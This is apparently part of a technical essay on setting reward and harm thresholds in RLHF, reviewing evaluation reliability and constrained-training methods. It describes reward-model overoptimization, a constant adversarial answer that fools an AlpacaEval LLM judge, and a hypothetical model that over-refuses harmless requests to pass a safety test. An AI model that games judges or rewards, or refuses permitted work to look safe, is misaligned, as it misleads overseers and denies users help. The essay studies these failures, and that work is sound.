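$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

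If noise and quality vary equally, the fraction is one half, so each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of real quality. The score overstates the improvement, but more optimisation never makes the answers worse.

Quality starts to fall when the policy produces kinds of answers that are rare in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model would learn to favour length. That rule works until the answers become longer than almost any in the data. Beyond that point, extra length still raises the score but makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error is the main cause of the decline in their experiments.

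Aouad and colleagues' theory supports this explanation. Their ideal proxy scores every answer at its expected true quality, given the available comparisons. An answer that the data doesn't cover gets an average score, so optimisation doesn't push the policy towards it. With such a proxy, true quality levels off as optimisation continues but doesn't fall. A decline therefore requires a reward model that is too confident about unfamiliar answers, as real ones often are.

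The two phases therefore differ in whether true quality still rises with the score for the answers the policy is now producing. The score rises in both phases, so it can't be used alone to tell them apart, and a reward threshold set on that score can lie in either. To find the turning point, developers need a separate measure of quality, as Moskovitz and colleagues did with their proxy points. The second judge in *Rubric Dropout* has the same purpose, but it works only if it doesn't share the first judge's weaknesses. If both judges give high scores to persuasive wrong answers, the two scores rise together and the gap between them stays small.

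## Can the evaluation that certifies the target be trusted?

After training, a developer needs a separate test to decide whether the model met its target. For chat models, a judge, either a person or an LLM, usually compares the new model's answers with another model's, and the developer counts how often the new model wins. With either kind of judge, details of the test can change the result by more than the improvement the developer wants to measure.

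### How an LLM judge produces a win rate

AlpacaEval, an automatic test that became popular in 2023 and 2024, is a simple example. It has 805 fixed instructions. For each instruction $x$, the model under test writes an answer $z_m$ and a baseline model writes an answer $z_b$. An LLM judge then estimates the probability $f(z_m, z_b, x)$ that the first answer is better. The win rate is the average:

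$$\text{win rate} = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[f(z_m, z_b, x)\big]$$

A model compared with itself scores 50%. A developer might set a target of, say, 60%.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a model can easily reach such a target by writing more. They used GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, the judge and the model under test, and changed only the instruction about length.

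| Instruction about length | Win rate | Win rate after length correction |
|---|---|---|
| Be as concise as possible | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

One extra sentence in the prompt was enough to pass 60%, although the model itself hadn't changed.

To get the corrected figures, Dubois and colleagues fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts:

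$$P(z_m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh(\Delta L)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so very long answers gain little over long ones. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. If the two models are equally good, $\phi$ is 0.6 and the new model's answers are one standard deviation longer, the judge prefers the new model 61% of the time, and the correction brings this back to 50%.

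Across 38 models, the correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and a ranking based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98, although this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). It also left some room for manipulation. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a small Llama model's corrected win rate still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length it aimed for.

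The correction can't separate padding from useful detail. GPT-4 Turbo's corrected score of 41.9% for concise answers may reflect a remaining bias, or the answers may have been so short that they left out things people needed.

### A constant answer with an 86.5% win rate

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a "null model" that answers every instruction with the same irrelevant text. The null model had a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time.

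The researchers designed the text to confuse the judge, which was again GPT-4 Turbo. Constant answers that contained only self-praise won less than 1% of the time. In this case, the length correction inflated the text's win rate above the uncorrected 76.9%, because the text was short.

Ordinary training may never produce such a text. But this result means a developer can't assume that a model with a high win rate answers the questions at all, and should read some of its responses.

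### How reliable are newer judges?

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad et al., 2026) compared twelve LLM judges with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a person had chosen the better answer or called a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The judges included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, so the latest models may do better.

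Of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people most often, in 68.8% of cases. A rule that ignored the answers and always gave the most common human verdict would have agreed in 66.0%, mainly because people so often chose a tie. On a measure that weights wins, losses and ties equally, Gemini scored 49.4 out of 100 and the rule scored 28.3. Only one person labelled each pair, though a second reviewed the label, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be reasonable differences of opinion.

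The researchers also changed the details of the test:

- **Prompt wording:** They asked for the same verdicts with three different prompts. Of the 35 combinations of language and criterion, only 4 had the same best judge under all three.
- **Answer order:** When they swapped the two answers, the judges kept their verdict 64.8% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 87.4% of the time, and a small Qwen model 31.1%.
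- **Length:** Judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. For overall quality, the gap was 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long, and almost zero when the lengths were similar.
- **Choice of judge:** In nine of twelve pairings, judges favoured answers from their own model family by 5.2 to 11.0 points. The largest effect was GPT-5's preference for GPT-4's answers.

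The answer shown first won 14 percentage points more often than it lost, averaged over the judges. If two models are equally good and a developer always puts the same one first, that model's win rate will be about 57%, counting ties as half a win.

Putting the answers in random order, as AlpacaEval does, removes the advantage of position but adds noise. In 19% of comparisons, the same position won in both orders. If random order decides those comparisons and a model wins 70% of the rest, its measured win rate drops to 66%. A developer with a target of 68% would then wrongly reject the model.

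Asking the judge to explain its verdicts doesn't reliably fix its mistakes. The explanations were coherent even when they supported the wrong answer. When the judge's verdict differed from the human one, people who read only the explanation could tell which verdict it supported 87% of the time.

### Checking a model against its own reward model

A developer who trains a model to reach a reward threshold could check the result with the reward model used in training. The check will probably pass, because training selected for answers that this reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. The same problem can arise, to a lesser degree, with a different reward model that makes similar mistakes.

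We can see this by extending the noise example from the previous section. Let $X$ be an answer's true quality, $\hat{X} = X + Z$ its score in training and $\hat{Y} = X + W$ its score in the final check. The errors $Z$ and $W$ average zero and are independent of $X$, and all three follow a joint normal distribution. If training finds answers that score $t$ points above the average $\mu$, the final check will on average show a gain of

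$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Y} - \mu \mid \hat{X} = \mu + t\big] = t\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Cov}(Z,W)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Suppose quality and both errors have a variance of 1, and training finds answers that score two points above average. Their true quality is then only one point above average.

| Model used for the final check | Measured gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model from training | 2.0 | 1.0 |
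| A model whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the reward model's | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| A model with independent errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the developer requires a gain of 1.5 points, the first two checks pass the model and the third correctly fails it. Testing on more prompts doesn't help, because the shared error doesn't average out.

Real judges do share errors. Mikhailov and colleagues measured agreement for the five best judges on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judges' agreement was 0.46 with each other but only 0.28 with people. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human label was different. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

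Using judges from several companies may not help much either, because judges from the same family agreed with each other barely more than judges from different families. It still makes sense to avoid a judge related to the model under test, since many judges favour models related to them.

Some of the experiments described earlier tested the model with the same scores or judge that had set its target. Latham and Moharrami's policy met its helpfulness floor on new data, but the learned scores used to check this had also set the floor and guided the training. SITAlign used GPT-4 both to choose the harmlessness threshold and to judge the finished answers. If GPT-4 overlooks some kind of harm, the threshold may be too low and the final test won't reveal it.

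### Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena

Human judges avoid some of these shared errors. The best-known test that uses them is Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena (now called Arena). A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

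Arena turns the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 10 points means about 51%.

In April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced an LMArena score of 1417 for its new model Maverick. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that people couldn't download. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, LMArena called this version a "customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which also noted that score differences between models were often marginal.

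Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena before the release. The researchers identified the variants by asking the site's anonymous models who had trained them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

Testing many variants can raise the published score even if all of them are equally good. Each variant's measured score is its true score plus luck in the votes it gets, and the variant with the highest score has probably been lucky. If the standard error is 10 points, the higher-scoring of two equally good variants will score about 6 points too high on average, the highest-scoring of ten about 15, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 20.

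Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted the same model twice under different names and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the two identical models' scores were within the expected margin of error. That is correct, but a developer who chooses the higher of two scores benefits from that error. Arena also said that any developer could test several variants, and that it published scores only for models available to the public.

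The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. The researchers' simulation isn't a good guide, because their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the simulation's variance arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

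New votes remove the luck, but developers still benefit from choosing the variant that best suits Arena's voters. Arena regards this as a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model. Willison objected that developers have an incentive to game the system if they can test dozens of models and publish only the best score. The Llama 4 case supports his concern, because Meta tuned a version for human preference and advertised its score alongside a different model.

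Developers can also train on the kind of questions a test uses. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge instead of human votes, so the model may not have gained as much on the real leaderboard.

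### Harmlessness tests that reward refusing

A test can also give a misleading result because it measures only one of the developer's goals. Suppose a developer tests two models on 100 dangerous requests and on 100 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. The results here are invented:

| Model | Safe responses to dangerous requests | Useful answers to harmless requests |
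|---|---|---|
| Careful model | 97 | 92 |
| Model that refuses anything alarming | 99 | 35 |

If the developer requires 98 safe responses and runs only the first test, the careful model fails and the other one passes. Only the second test, which measures over-refusal, shows that the passing model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. A general helpfulness test may miss this, because few everyday questions sound dangerous.

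Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. These are Meta's own measurements, and they cover only those topics, not harmless questions about medicines or chemicals.

Comparing two models' harmlessness on everyday prompts poses a different problem because both answers are usually safe. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, which excluded refusals, people called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie. Even if one model had won all the rest, its win rate would have been only 52.7%, counting each tie as half a win. LLM judges chose ties much less often. On safety in Yoruba, three of them agreed with people just 6% of the time because they almost always picked a winner. A developer who sees a harmlessness win rate of 65% on such prompts should therefore suspect that the judge is responding to something other than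 safety.

### Kind answers that miss the goal

An answer can be safe, polite and pleasant to read without helping. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) gives the example of someone who has just lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A useful answer might acknowledge the fear and tell them to file for unemployment benefits today, while a poor one tells them to take their time and lean on friends without giving any practical steps.

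Ariel and Laban call this goal displacement. To measure it, raters imagine deleting every sentence that only offers support and judge whether the rest is still a complete answer. They rate the severity from 0 to 3, and an answer counts as displaced if the average rating is at least 2.

The benchmark has 230 scenarios on subjects such as health, money and work. In 130 of them, some fact stands in the way of the obvious answer, such as a missed deadline, and in half of these the person is also distressed. Another 35 test the opposite failure, where someone wants only comfort and the model gives unrequested advice. The two researchers scored 4,134 answers from 18 models without knowing which model had written them. Here are some of the results:

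| Model | Support in place of help | Advice in place of comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.3% | 5.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.1% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.7% | 34.3% |

The newer models rarely gave support in place of help. But the scenarios don't represent ordinary conversations, because the researchers wrote them all and kept only those likely to cause this failure in at least one leading model.

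Models with higher Arena scores generally failed less often, with a correlation of −0.71 between score and failure rate across 15 models. GPT-4o was an exception, ranking among the strongest models on the Arena but failing in 17% of the 130 scenarios.

Tests for flattery wouldn't reliably catch this problem either. In a separate set of 80 answers, human raters found 28 that were sycophantic and 6 that were displaced, but only 3 that were both. A model can praise someone's plan and still explain what is wrong with it, or avoid flattery and still give no useful advice.

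Training on preferences may reduce the problem. Ariel and Laban compared versions of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, from different stages of training. In scenarios with both an obstacle and distress, the failure rate was 52.3% both before and after training on example answers. It fell to 13.8% after DPO, which trains on preference pairs. This comparison covers only one model family, and two LLM judges provided the scores, with some human checks.

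The LLM judges were least reliable at rating the severity of displacement, which is what the benchmark measures. On a subset of 191 answers, two outside raters' agreement on severity was 0.82 with the researchers but only 0.49 with the LLM judges, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ariel and Laban therefore recommend LLM judges for screening new models, but want people to score any comparison developers publish.

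## Which methods make the result depend less on the choice?

Developers rarely have a strong reason to limit average harm to −3 rather than −2.5, yet that choice can change the model. Researchers have proposed several ways to make the exact number matter less or to choose it later, but all of them still require the developer to set some other number.

### A safety margin and a final test

A model can stay within a limit on average harm in training but exceed it in use, because the training average comes from a finite sample. To prevent this, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) propose a method called HC-RLHF in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They divide the prompts into two sets, train on one and test the finished model on the other.

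During training, the model has to satisfy a deliberately pessimistic limit:

$$\text{average harm} + K \times \text{standard deviation of harm} \le \tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the limit the developer wants and $K$ sets the size of the safety margin. The finished model then answers $m$ held-out prompts. If its harm scores have average $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, it passes when

$$\bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le \tau$$

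The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the failure probability $\delta$, which the developer sets. A model whose true average harm is above the limit passes this test with probability at most $\delta$. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

The researchers used a failure probability of $\delta = 0.1$ and 4,000 test prompts. If the harm scores have a standard deviation of 8 (an invented figure), the measured average must be at least 0.16 points below the limit. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.01 raises this margin only to 0.29, so the choice of $\delta$ hardly matters with a test set this large. With 400 prompts and $\delta = 0.1$, the margin would be 0.51.

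The margin in training is much larger. Its formula is

$$K = 4\,\frac{t_B}{\sqrt B} + 2\,\frac{t_m}{\sqrt m}$$

where $B$ is the number of answers in a training batch, and $t_B$ and $t_m$ are the t-factors for the two sample sizes. The researchers enlarged the margin because training checks the same prompts repeatedly, which makes a model look safer than it is. They chose the factors 4 and 2 because these gave a good balance in their experiments. With batches of 128 answers, $K$ is about 0.5, so training aims for about four points below the limit, roughly 25 times the margin that the final test needs. The hand-picked factors therefore affect the model far more than $\delta$ does.

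In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a limit of zero, every model passed the test and met the limit on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen only about 4% of the time. But the trials resampled the same data, so they weren't fully independent, and a limit of zero may have been easy to meet.

The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model once at each of five limits. HC-RLHF and Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF both met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. Since HC-RLHF aims below the stated limit, a fairer comparison would give Safe RLHF a stricter limit too.

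GPT-4o-mini rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 of 100 comparisons and less helpful in 30. A stricter limit can't by itself raise the best achievable helpfulness, so this gain probably has another cause, perhaps a difference in the training algorithm.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- **The same kinds of prompts:** It doesn't hold if users ask more dangerous questions than the test set contains.
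- **A roughly normal average:** This is reasonable with thousands of prompts. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the assumption for scores with a known range, but if harm scores span 80 points, it requires a margin of about 1.4 points instead of 0.16.
- **A single attempt:** Suppose a developer keeps retraining after each failure and every new model is exactly at the limit. Over ten attempts, each with fresh test prompts, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%.

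A more serious problem is that HC-RLHF can guarantee with 90% confidence that average harm is below zero, but nothing in the training data makes zero the border between safe and unsafe. The researchers trained their cost model only on comparisons and left out the safety labels that Dai and colleagues had used to fix the zero point.

### Penalising only the violations

Rectified policy optimization (RePO), the method of Peng and colleagues, gives no credit for harm scores below zero, so safe answers can't offset dangerous ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes a similar-looking method, CS-RLHF, that applies the penalty to the average. With the KL penalty left out, the two objectives are

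$$\text{RePO:}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\max(0, c)]$$

$$\text{CS-RLHF:}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \lambda\,\max(0,\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - d)$$

Peng and colleagues give an example of two answers with harm scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which is below the limit of zero, so CS-RLHF applies no penalty. RePO counts the −10 as zero, so it applies an average penalty of $2.5\lambda$.

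The difference matters less with CS-RLHF's own cost model, whose scores run from 0 to 1. Because scores can't be negative, a very safe answer can't offset much harm. For example, if the average score is at most 0.05, at most a tenth of the answers can score 0.5 or higher.

Peng and colleagues tested RePO on two models and measured the share of safe answers:

| Method | Alpaca, cost model | Alpaca, GPT-4o | Llama, cost model | Llama, GPT-4o |
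|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.0% | 23.7% | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO also raised the average helpfulness score slightly, while Safe RLHF lowered it. The cost model was also used in training, so GPT-4o's evaluations are more independent, but they mostly covered answers to different prompts.

The rectified penalty was not the only difference between RePO and Safe RLHF in Peng and colleagues' comparison, although they treat it as the only one. For Llama, they gave RePO a learning rate 2.5 times as high, and for Alpaca, they compared RePO with a model that Dai and colleagues had already released. Their training curves are better evidence because they repeated those runs with five random seeds. In one comparison, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training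 with Safe RLHF, while only a few were unsafe with RePO.

RePO needs a cap on its penalty weight, $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ rises whenever a batch contains a violation and never falls. A language model almost always has some small chance of giving an unsafe answer, so without a cap $\lambda$ would keep growing. Peng and colleagues set the cap at 15 for Alpaca and 80 for Llama. They also scaled down the helpfulness part of the objective by different amounts, so the weight on harm relative to helpfulness could reach 150 for Alpaca and 1,600 for Llama. A developer with a new model would have little idea which cap and scaling to try first.

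### Does a fixed penalty remove the need for tuning?

CS-RLHF keeps $\lambda$ fixed throughout training. Its main theorem shows that if rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in size and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the best policy under the penalised objective exceeds the harm limit by at most $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 10, a developer who will tolerate an excess of 0.1 needs a $\lambda$ of at least 100 for this guarantee.

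If a policy exceeded the limit by more than $\varepsilon$, its penalty would be larger than $R_{\max}$, the highest reward any policy can get, so its objective would be negative. A policy that meets the limit has no penalty and would do better. The proof assumes that the best such policy has an average reward of at least zero. If rewards can be negative, $\lambda$ must be $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ to guarantee the result.

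A better argument for a fixed penalty is that the developer only has to choose a number that is high enough. If the penalty is higher than the optimal Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda^*$, the penalty for breaking the limit outweighs the gain, so the best policy meets the limit. With an ordinary fixed weight, a number that is slightly too high can change the model a lot, as in the cleaning-products example.

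But the developer doesn't know $\lambda^*$ in advance, and it can rise steeply as the limit tightens, as it did for Chittepu and colleagues.

A penalty that is too high can also cause problems in practice. In one experiment in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, a fixed $\lambda$ of 30 moved all the answers into the safe region but left many with low helpfulness scores. In theory, any excess above $\lambda^*$ should be harmless. The difference may arise because the batch average is noisy, so it crosses the limit by chance and each crossing triggers a large correction.

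The researchers chose their final $\lambda$ by trying several values, and they describe the choice as "task-dependent". So a fixed penalty removes the need to update $\lambda$ during training, but the developer still has to tune it. The mathematics makes this clear too:

$$-\lambda\,\max(0,\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-d) = \min_{0\le \ell\le\lambda}\ -\ell\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-d)$$

The right-hand side is the usual Lagrangian term with a multiplier $\ell$ that can't exceed $\lambda$. CS-RLHF's penalty weight is therefore equivalent to a cap on an ordinary multiplier.

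To separate the penalty from the new cost model, the researchers trained all four combinations and had people judge the answers:

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Changing multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Changing multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

With the old cost model, the fixed penalty raised the share of safe answers by 6.3 points. Changing only the cost model raised it by 11.3 points, and making both changes raised it by 29.6 points. The definition of harm therefore mattered more than the form of the penalty when each changed alone.

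The researchers took the prompts from their own dataset, part of which they had used to train the new cost model. They also report that Safe RLHF's cost model matched only 578 of 1,000 safety labels, mostly because it rated safe answers as unsafe, though Dai and colleagues had reported much higher agreement. The two teams may have used different data or settings, so the comparison could understate how well the older method works.

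### Limits on the whole distribution

A rectified penalty at zero treats one answer with a harm score of 10 the same as ten answers with a score of 1. A developer who cares especially about the worst answers can compare the whole distribution of harm scores with a benchmark, such as the starting model's distribution. Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD, a related method from 2026, imposes such a constraint, known as stochastic dominance.

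The simplest version, first-order dominance, requires

$$P(c_{\text{new}} > z) \le P(c_{\text{benchmark}} > z) \quad \text{for every } z$$

At every level of harm, the new model must exceed that level no more often than the benchmark does. Suppose eight of a benchmark's ten answers score −2 and two score 3, while nine of a new model's answers score −4 and one scores 7:

| | Benchmark | New model |
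|---|---|---|
| Average harm | −1.0 | −2.9 |
| Answers above 0 | 20% | 10% |
| Answers above 5 | 0% | 10% |

The new model has a lower average and fewer unsafe answers, but it fails the dominance test because its worst answer is worse than anything in the benchmark.

RAD uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. When each answer has a single score, this means sorting each model's answers from least to most harmful and pairing them in order. First-order dominance holds if the new model's answer is no more harmful than the other model's in every pair. Here the new model's answer in the last pair scores 7 and the other model's scores 3, so the test fails.

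The developer must now choose a benchmark, and a poor one makes the requirement too easy, as with floors relative to the reference model. The comparison can also hide where harm occurs. If a model gives worse medical advice and better legal advice, the sorted scores may be exactly the same as before. Because the worst answers are rare, a developer needs a lot of test data to compare them reliably.

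### Relaxing a limit that costs too much

Resilient constrained learning, an approach from general machine learning, lets training loosen a limit at a price. Suppose a developer wants average helpfulness to be at least $J$ but will accept $J-u$. As before, $V$ is the best value of safety minus the KL penalty for a given floor. Training then solves

$$\max_{u\ge 0}\; V(J-u) - h(u)$$

where $h(u)$ is the charge for relaxing the floor by $u$. At the best $u$, the saving from relaxing the floor a little further, $\lambda$, equals the extra charge, $h'(u)$. With several limits and the same charge for each, this rule relaxes the most expensive limits most.

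In the cleaning-products example, suppose the penalty for lowering the floor by $u$ is $h(u) = 10u^2$. Keeping a floor of 0.6 sacrifices little safety, so the floor falls only to 0.58. Keeping a floor of 0.9 sacrifices much more, so it falls to 0.77, which raises average safety from 0.30 to 0.69. A developer who had unknowingly set the floor in the steep part of the curve would therefore do much less damage.

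The result still depends on the charge. If it doubles to $20u^2$, the floor of 0.9 falls to 0.83. Relaxing a limit is also riskier when the limit is on harm. Keeping such a limit may greatly reduce the measured reward because the reward model rates the dangerous answers it should prevent as very helpful. None of the constrained RLHF experiments described in earlier sections relaxes its limits this way.

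### Several reward models instead of one

Developers can also guard against errors in the score by training several reward models and combining their scores. Suppose three models score two of the replies to the question about the missed tablet, again with invented numbers:

| Reply | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 | 2 |
| Confident instruction | 5, 4, 0 | 3.00 | 0 |

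The confident instruction ranks first by average score, and the explanation ranks first by lowest score. A compromise is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. Here any multiple above about 0.2 ranks the explanation first. The developer has to choose this multiple or one of the other rules.

Combining reward models helps less if they make the same mistakes. For example, models trained on the same human ratings can learn the same bias towards long or flattering answers. In the noise example from the previous section, where quality and errors vary equally, each point gained on a single reward model's score corresponded to half a point of true quality. Each point gained on the average score of five models corresponds to 0.83 points of true quality if their errors are independent, but only 0.63 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even averaging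 an unlimited number of models would not raise the figure above 0.67.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of using the lowest score to a continuous set of objectives. Its method trains the policy against the worst objective within a distance $d_0$ of the estimated one. The experiments include a language-model safety task, but mainly to check that the algorithm converges. The developer has to choose $d_0$. At zero, the method is the same as ordinary training, while a very large value trains the policy against objectives that nobody holds.

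### Choosing from a family of models

A developer can also compare the answers selected under a range of thresholds before setting one. This is fairly easy with the method of Chittepu and colleagues, as with SITAlign, because neither needs retraining. However, selecting among complete answers requires the model to write many answers to each question.

Another option is to train two models with the same KL weight, $\pi_0$ with no weight on harm and $\pi_\Lambda$ with the largest weight, $\Lambda$, that the developer would consider. If both reach their optimum, the best policy for any weight in between is

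$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)^{1-\lambda/\Lambda}\;\pi_\Lambda(y\mid x)^{\lambda/\Lambda}$$

This follows from the exponential formula for the best policy. If $\pi_0$ gives a full answer nine times as often as a partial one and $\pi_\Lambda$ does the reverse, the policy halfway between them gives both equally often.

The formula is exact for complete answers, but chat models write one token at a time. Chittepu and colleagues explain that an exact rule for the next token would have to account for every possible continuation, which is impractical. Mixing the two models token by token is therefore only an approximation.

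A family of models shows the developer how sensitive the result is to the threshold, but doesn't reduce that sensitivity. In the cleaning-products example, a developer who saw the whole curve would notice the bend at 0.7. They should then test the chosen model on new prompts, because the setting that looks best out of many probably does so partly by luck.

### Has the judgement only moved?

One objection to all these methods is that they replace one arbitrary number with another:

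| Method | What the developer still chooses | Possible basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| HC-RLHF | Harm limit, failure probability and training margin | Cost of releasing an unsafe model, for the failure probability |
| RePO | Cap on the penalty | Trial runs |
| CS-RLHF | Harm limit and penalty weight | An estimate of the multiplier, for the penalty |
| Stochastic dominance | Benchmark | A model that people already accept |
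| Resilient constraints | Charge for relaxing a limit | How much a shortfall matters |
| Several reward models | Rule for combining scores | Accuracy on new human ratings |
| A family of models | Which model to release | Answers at each setting |

The objection is correct, but some of these numbers are much easier to justify than others. A failure probability of 10% has the same meaning for every model, unlike a penalty cap of 80, which means nothing outside one training set-up. People who know nothing about reward models can also discuss whether a 10% failure probability is low enough.

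Developers could also replace the limit on the average harm score with one that has a plain meaning: the share of the finished model's answers that people label unsafe. If 299 answers to randomly chosen prompts are all labelled safe, the developer can be 95% confident that the model gives unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of such prompts. Both percentages are still choices, and the labellers still need a definition of "unsafe", but neither percentage depends on where a cost model's zero lies.
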